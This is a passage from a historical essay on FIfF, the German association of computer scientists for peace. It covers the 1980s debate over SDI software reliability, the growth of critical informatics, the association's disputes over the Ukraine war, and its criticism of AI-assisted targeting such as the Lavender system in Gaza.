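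Kreowski built a story around such a test for a talk at FIfF's 1986 conference in Berlin. In the story, some time between 1995 and 2005, technicians check the electrical systems of seven American battle stations in orbit by partly switching off the power. Because of a design and programming error, the on-board computers mistake this for an attack. Tension with the Soviet Union is high, and the president, afraid of losing the shield, orders three nuclear missiles fired at targets around Moscow. The Soviet Union fires back from its submarines before the two sides stop. More than 400 people die. A thousand-page inquiry report blames a long chain of unlucky circumstances and recommends measures to rule out "human error".

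Kreowski's story shows how a defensive system could start a war without any nuclear weapon being under automatic control, though not how likely such a war would be. A supporter of SDI could object that a shield firing at nothing kills nobody. The Eastport panel stated that the space-based weapons could not do damage on the ground, and it thought that the sensors might even give leaders more time to decide. In the story, however, the deaths come from a nuclear strike ordered by a human being, not from the shield. The danger comes from connecting the shield to the missiles behind it, and the panel expected early sensors to serve both.

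Kreowski mainly attacked the excuse at the end. He argued that when a technology is new and still easy to reject, its advocates never admit that it has failed and blame the operators instead. His examples were the Challenger space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor, both destroyed that year.

### Professional or political criticism

Parnas was not the first to take the software problem to the public. Jacky writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that he believes his June 1985 article in The Atlantic was the first in a popular magazine to explain it. He also reported on a debate about SDI computing, held at MIT that autumn, for the newsletter of CPSR, the American organisation on which FIfF was modelled.

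CPSR circulated Parnas's essays, although he did not share all of its objections to computers in nuclear weapons research. Finn and DuPont write that the group preferred technical arguments partly because its first president, Brian Cantwell Smith, wanted it to concentrate on the limits of computing, where its members were experts. While other peace groups questioned the ethics of the arms race, CPSR questioned whether the computers would work. Its members gained credibility because they risked jobs and research contracts by doing so. The approach also let people with different politics work together.

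The technical criticism got results that moral criticism alone would probably not have achieved. Parnas testified before a congressional committee in December 1985 (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). Congress also ordered its Office of Technology Assessment to study SDI, including whether its software requirements were achievable.

McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of playing politics. He wrote in a letter that July that scientists who called reliable SDI software impossible were speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. That is unfair to Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to weapons in general. His motives also have no bearing on whether the argument about testing is correct.

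A bigger weakness is that supporters can treat a technical objection as a reason for more research. Offutt granted that current programming methods would probably not be reliable enough, but replied that the purpose of SDI was to find better ones. Some of Parnas's colleagues agreed with him that the software was impossible but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research, so more evidence about software would not have changed their minds. Parnas answered them partly on practical grounds, calling military research funding wasteful, but he also asked whether it was honest to take money that the public was spending on a false hope.

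The Berliners who challenged him at TAPSOFT therefore had a point, because whether an untrustworthy shield is worth having, or would provoke the other side to build more missiles, is a political question. The professional argument was still the better one to lead with, because Reagan's promise depended on software and supporters of nuclear weapons could check the argument without first changing their politics.

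Parnas did not keep the two apart for long. In January 1987 he told his interviewer that SDI was dangerous because it would stimulate the building of more nuclear weapons, and that he wanted no more contracts with the US military. He would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, but he could imagine developing precise weapons for a kind of international police force. He was also unimpressed by the peace movement. About 3,000 scientists and students had attended a peace congress in Hamburg in November 1986, but he thought it had little value because it had produced few new ideas and no new converts. In her 2021 speech, Floyd recalled the same congress as impressive. FIfF evidently did not hold Parnas's opinion against him, since his curriculum vitae lists a FIfF prize from 2001.

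Floyd spent her 1987 research semester at Stanford, close to CPSR's base in Palo Alto. Two of CPSR's leading members, Terry Winograd and Lucy Suchman, were friends of hers, and she used the stay to connect FIfF and CPSR. The groups stayed on friendly terms, but as far as she knows they never worked together on anything substantial.

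## From Cold War protest to critical informatics, 1986 to today

In her 2003 talk in Oberquelle's volume, Floyd listed four concerns that she thought had shaped the German debate about computers since the 1970s: computers at work, computers in arms technology, data protection and privacy, and the equation of human beings with machines. Missile defence belonged only to the second. She compared the four concerns to a coordinate system for placing the many strands of the debate. Students, trade unionists and peace activists shared these worries, but many struggled to express them clearly, and hardly anyone welcomed such discussions.

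FIfF grew out of concern about arms technology, but its longer name left room for other concerns. This helps explain how it outlasted the missiles and became part of what Germans call critical informatics, in which computer scientists examine the social, political and military effects of their own field.

### Offices, unions and East Berlin

In 1986 FIfF's Berlin group held the association's second annual conference, "Umdenken in der Informatik" (rethinking informatics), at the Technical University. Floyd used the same phrase in FIfF-Kommunikation for what she had wanted FIfF to promote from the start, so her programme had evidently caught on, at least in Berlin. The conference kept the military theme, with Kreowski telling his story of an accidental war in orbit.

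Meanwhile, interactive systems and desktop computers were arriving in offices. Floyd recalls that computer scientists discussed the consequences with people from other disciplines and trade unions. Within informatics, these consequences concerned software engineers, people working on "informatics and society" (the university subject on the effects of computing) and people in software ergonomics, the new field of fitting programs to their users.

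The unions needed such contacts. Since 1972 German law had given works councils, the elected representatives of a company's staff, a say when an employer introduced equipment that monitored employees. But a works council could hardly use this right unless somebody explained what the software recorded. After talks in 1980, Thomas Barthel and Weizenbaum had founded FORBIT, a centre for research and advice on information technology, and they also held events for people from companies.

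Contact across the Wall went through Floyd's friend Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, a professor at the Humboldt University in East Berlin. She says that politics limited what he could do, but that he was convincingly committed from the beginning. The connection was somewhat risky for an association that did not want to follow any political direction, because the East German government welcomed protest against NATO's missiles but suppressed independent protest against Soviet ones. Floyd mentions no quarrel about this and stresses that a nuclear war would have endangered both German states.

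### Responsibility as a method

Floyd's own answer to the problem of computers at work was a way of building software called STEPS, short for Softwaretechnik für evolutionäre, partizipative Systementwicklung (software engineering for evolutionary, participatory system development). It starts from how people work and communicate. Developers and users try out prototypes, which are simple working models of the program. The developers then deliver a version, people use it in their jobs, and the developers redesign the next version based on that experience. This makes responsibility part of the method, because the people whose work will change can object while the program is still easy to alter, and everyday use exposes misplaced trust in it. Floyd recalls that mainstream software engineers in the 1980s considered the approach unscientific. She says it has since won recognition worldwide, although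 Schinzel and Kreowski add that practitioners by no means always follow her ideas.

STEPS protects a program's users better than it protects other people affected by the program. In the laudatio, Schinzel described a 93-year-old friend who had no smartphone, computer or email address. She said that a Covid test station turns such a person away because it cannot register him. User feedback would never have included him, so she and Kreowski wanted designers to involve affected non-users as well. STEPS also depends on repeated use, so it could not have worked for a missile defence system that had to succeed the first time.

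### The 1991 congress and the turn to civil topics

In September 1991 scientists from East and West met at the Technical University of Berlin for the congress "Challenges – Science and Peace in a Rapidly Changing Environment". FIfF was a co-organiser, Wolfgang Hesse led a working group on responsibility, and Floyd gave a talk, "Science and Ethics", published in the proceedings the following year. That summer, fifty years after the German army invaded the Soviet Union, the programme committee had met in Leningrad, which would soon be called St Petersburg again. Floyd found the conversations with Soviet colleagues there unforgettable. She regards the congress as both the high point and the end of the scientists' peace work in the Cold War.

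She moved to the University of Hamburg that year and regretfully withdrew from active work in FIfF. She credits Keil and Kreowski with carrying the association on. Her withdrawal was probably fairly gradual. Streibl's references in FIfF-Kommunikation include a 1994 interview with Floyd and Ralf Klischewski marking the third birthday of the initiative "Informatik für eine lebenswerte Welt" (informatics for a world worth living in), whose members discussed other directions for research and development, including ecological ones.

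As the arms race became less urgent, FIfF worked more on civil topics. One working group deals with the raw materials used to make computers and the working conditions in their production. FIfF also belongs to Bits & Bäume (bits and trees), an alliance of environmental, digital policy and development organisations that has held conferences on digitalisation and sustainability since 2018.

But FIfF never gave up its original subject. Its 2001 conference in Bremen opened less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and a radio station broadcast a discussion on informatics and war live from the conference. War and peace was also the theme of its conference in Aachen a few years later.

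### What the movement achieved

Floyd called the results of the 1980s considerable. She listed research on the effects of information technology, legal rules for the use of computers, workplace agreements, new approaches to design, and a view of informatics centred on people rather than technology. She credited these results to scientific work and political engagement in general, without singling out FIfF.

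That is wise, especially for data protection. West Germany already had a federal data protection law in the 1970s, and the Constitutional Court stopped the census half a year before FIfF was founded. Workplace agreements are a better example of what critical computer scientists could contribute, since works councils needed their knowledge. Case studies would be needed to show how much difference the advice made.

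In a call for articles for FIfF-Kommunikation in 2024, Jörg Pohle and Stefan Hügel wrote that after more than fifty years of data protection laws, developers were still far from building privacy-friendly systems on a broad scale.

The movement also influenced universities. Hamburg has taught the social effects of computing since the 1970s. It set up a group for applied and socially oriented informatics in the 1980s and added a four-semester series on informatics, people and society in the late 1990s. In Bremen, Streibl has taught the subject for more than thirty years.

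FIfF nevertheless sees informatics and society declining as a field nationally. In FIfF-Kommunikation in 2022, it wrote that the field had peaked at the beginning of the 1990s and had been steadily dismantled since. It hoped that two Berlin institutes, one named after Weizenbaum, would provide new impetus, but demanded that every informatics faculty support teaching and research on the subject.

FIfF gave no figures for this claim, and there are counterexamples. Hamburg extended its teaching after the supposed peak, and Keil's group in Paderborn only began in the mid-1990s. Since both departments had professors who cared about the subject, they may well be exceptions. Testing the claim would require a count of professorships over the years.

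### Good intentions and competence

Keil thought the subject's weakness was partly its own fault. In his 2003 lecture in Oberquelle's volume, he said that "informatics and society" was neither unified nor broadly convincing, and called its name unfortunate or even misleading. He preferred "contextual informatics", the study of how information technology and the setting where people use it affect each other. For example, a program may contain a model of how customers or employees behave. Once the program is in use, people learn from it or protect their interests against it. Their behaviour changes, the model no longer fits, and the developers have to revise it.

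Studying such a loop requires knowledge of computing. Keil wanted other disciplines to study the effects that don't require this knowledge, since computer scientists are not competent to design workplaces just because computers change them. He also insisted that the answer to a research question must be open, because otherwise, he said, researchers write essays that profess their convictions.

He applied the same standard to responsibility, which he thought nobody could divide or delegate. In his view, every computer scientist has to act responsibly in their own work, and specialising in social questions does not make anyone a better person. He considered good intentions praiseworthy but insufficient: "One must not only want to, but also be able to."

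This warning came from a friend, as Keil had helped bring Floyd into FIfF. It is persuasive as a rule for a university subject that has to win over other computer scientists, but less helpful for an association, because people who all share a responsibility can easily fail to act on it.

Ingo Ruhmann and Ute Bernhardt, who sat on FIfF's board from 1991 to 1998, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in FIfF-Kommunikation in 2024. They believe that FIfF's warnings about cyberattacks and digital warfare were correct but went unheeded. In their view, technical explanations have no political effect unless FIfF also names the people who develop, finance and deploy the systems. Keil would presumably ask what qualifies a computer scientist to do this. The best answer is that FIfF can work with qualified people, as it did with the unions.

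Bernd Neumann saw the same conflict from the side of AI research. He recalls that socially oriented researchers in Hamburg complained that AI had no connection to society, while AI researchers objected that their critics had no proper methods. The students' question about pattern recognition in cruise missiles did not persuade him that a field with civil uses should be banned, but he said discussing it had sharpened people's understanding of scientists' responsibility. Verbmobil, a later AI project in which Hamburg took part, included social research from the start.

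Neumann also remembers a discussion at an AI spring school about what the public expected of such systems. The participants reached the seemingly paradoxical conclusion that people should treat complex AI systems more like human beings, because nobody expects humans to be free of error, while many expect a computer to run like a Swiss watch. The comparison would reduce misplaced trust in programs, as Floyd wanted, but it would do so by encouraging people to equate humans with machines, which she opposed.

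FIfF's members still disagree about how to talk about AI. Frieder Nake, a pioneer of computer art, argued in the anniversary issue that a computer left to itself can only do what is computable, that intelligence is the opposite of the computable, and that a machine can therefore never show intelligence. The second claim is a definition, so no achievement by a machine could count against it, and it is of little use in deciding whether to trust a particular system with a particular job. In the same issue, Floyd wanted FIfF to study generative AI with researchers who specialise in it, which is more promising and closer to what Keil had asked for.

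### A medal and another war

FIfF awarded Floyd its Weizenbaum medal in Munich in November 2021. Earlier recipients were Weizenbaum, Parnas and Wolfgang Coy, who had shaped the field of informatics and society. FIfF said her 1984 paper was still relevant after almost forty years. Floyd noticed that nobody else of her generation had come, and that the many young people she met there "tick differently".

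Three months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. FIfF and other groups took a position early, and their first press release set off a fierce email argument among FIfF's members. In a May 2022 postscript to her speech, written for FIfF-Kommunikation, Floyd described older members trying to defend their past positions and younger ones still working out their own. She reminded her contemporaries that their convictions came from a world of two hostile blocs, which had ended in 1989. She advised the veterans to support the young but let them decide which political position to take.

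In his letter to members in the same issue, Hügel wrote that Germany must support Ukraine and help prevent a further Russian advance, but he also asked whether delivering ever heavier weapons would end in nuclear escalation. To him, pacifism meant preventing wars through foresight, and military force was the very last resort. He did not explain how, without heavier weapons, Ukraine could stop an army that had already invaded. He quoted a *Spiegel* editorial's warning that aiming only at Putin's defeat would lead to a great war, and that aiming only to keep NATO out would mean the end of Ukraine.

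Floyd's advice was generous, and it suited an association whose future depends on its younger members. But it does not settle the dispute, because the danger of escalation is just as real when old people point it out. She did not keep entirely silent herself, and in FIfF-Kommunikation in 2024 she called the fortieth anniversary painful. She wrote that the absence of war was not enough for her and that she wanted a peace that gives all peoples freedom and self-determination.

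Karin Vosseberg and Andreas Spillner affirmed in the same issue that nations must have the right to defend themselves and that others must not abandon them. They also wanted a special fund for preventing wars to match the one for the German armed forces. The issue's editors rejected the government's goal of making society "kriegstüchtig" (fit for war). FIfF also signed a declaration defending the civil clauses that some universities use to exclude military research.

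FIfF warned in its anniversary memorandum, *Informatiker:innen für Frieden* (computer scientists for peace), that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East could each grow into a world war. Its magazine, FIfF-Kommunikation, has maintained this position. In the first issue of 2026, Heinz Bierbaum calls militarisation a dangerous wrong path. FIfF remains small, and Schinzel and Kreowski concede that its voice still does not reach far enough. Rainer Rehak, one of its chairs, also serves as an expert witness for parliaments and courts, according to Bits & Bäume (2026).

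### Software that selects targets

FIfF set out its position on military AI most fully in *Targeted Killing*, a paper it wrote in 2024 with the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an organisation critical of the military, and a working group against armed drones. The paper, printed in FIfF-Kommunikation, relies on interviews with soldiers about the war in Gaza by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for the magazine *+972*. The soldiers said the army used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected members of Hamas by comparing their behaviour and communications with those of known members. The army used another program to detect when a marked person had entered his home, and then bombed the house, usually at night and with his family inside.

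Abraham's sources said that intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and judged about 90 per cent of the results correct. The people marked in error included police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of Hamas members, whose patterns resembled those of members, and people who had taken over a member's old phone. The army also trained the system on data about low-ranking members and civil administrators, which made it mark more people, up to 37,000 on some days. The sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted 5 to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking target, and sometimes more than 100 for a commander.

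FIfF and its partners demanded that states outlaw targeted killing with such systems as a war crime. They argued that the technology still makes the same deadly errors as in the American drone war, that it creates psychological distance from the victims, and that soldiers cannot hand over responsibility for killing to a machine.

The argument from error is the easiest to check. If one in ten of 37,000 people was marked wrongly, that is an alarming 3,700 people. But this argument would weaken if the software improved. The objection to bombing a low-ranking fighter's family would still hold, because a flawless Lavender would identify more of the intended homes. The paper ends by comparing such systems to a large, imprecise bomb, and so emphasizes the argument from error.

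The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. FIfF's paper reports several defences of the technology itself. One soldier Abraham interviewed had more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin believes machines could behave more humanely in battle than people do. Gary Schaal, who leads GhostPlay, a research project for the German armed forces, hopes faster data processing will give soldiers more time for informed and ethical decisions.

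The point about grief is serious, because human judgement in war is not a safe standard. But the same soldier said the machine's coldness had made the killing easier. An army that makes fewer errors per strike may still kill more civilians if it strikes more often. Whether soldiers use the time they save for reflection or for more targets depends on their orders.

In *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* (more AI for defence and resilience), the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, makes a different case for military AI. It sees serious gaps in what the German armed forces can do on the digital battlefield, and calls for basic trust in the country's own AI-supported capabilities so that decisions and innovation do not stall. Floyd's professional limit suggests that such trust should follow evidence about a particular system. But doing without these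 systems is also a disadvantage if an attacker has them, and *Targeted Killing* does not weigh this.

Some of FIfF's demands have since reached the mainstream of the profession. *Thesenpapier Militarisierung der Forschung* (theses on the militarisation of research) cites a 2019 statement in which the GI called for international law to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. But such a ban would probably not cover Lavender as long as a human orders each strike.

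The theses go further and demand a ban on research into autonomous weapons, which raises Neumann's problem again. Software that recognises people in a camera image can guide a weapon or a rescue robot, and researchers often cannot know which it will be used for. FIfF's demand on targeted killing avoids this problem because it concerns a practice rather than research. It would be hard to enforce, though, because inspectors would have to find out how an army uses its software. Friedensgutachten (2026), the annual report of Germany's peace research institutes, warns that civil technology can have military uses, but also suggests that Germany explore how AI could help verify compliance with arms control agreements.
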